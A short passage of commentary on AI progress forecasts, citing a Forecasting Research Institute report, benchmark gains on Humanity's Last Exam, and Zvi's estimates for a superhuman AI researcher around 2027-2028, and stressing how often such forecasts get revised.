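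The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent results suggest its median expert is also substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. Clark notes that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many academic subjects, rose from 8% in January 2025 to 67.7% in autumn 2026. The panel's 2050 forecast therefore looks late, but these gains don't show how late, because AI can become excellent at exam questions long before it can do every professional's job.

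Zvi argues that many people who changed their forecasts in November were correcting an old mistake, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress for months. He also thinks some have now overcorrected by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and he would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were no slowdown and still nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

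The size of these revisions shows the uncertainty better than any single date does. In about a year and a half, one experienced team delayed its forecast dates by several years and then moved them several years earlier, each time mostly in response to a few months of new data. A 2027 date based on the latest revision could easily move by years again.
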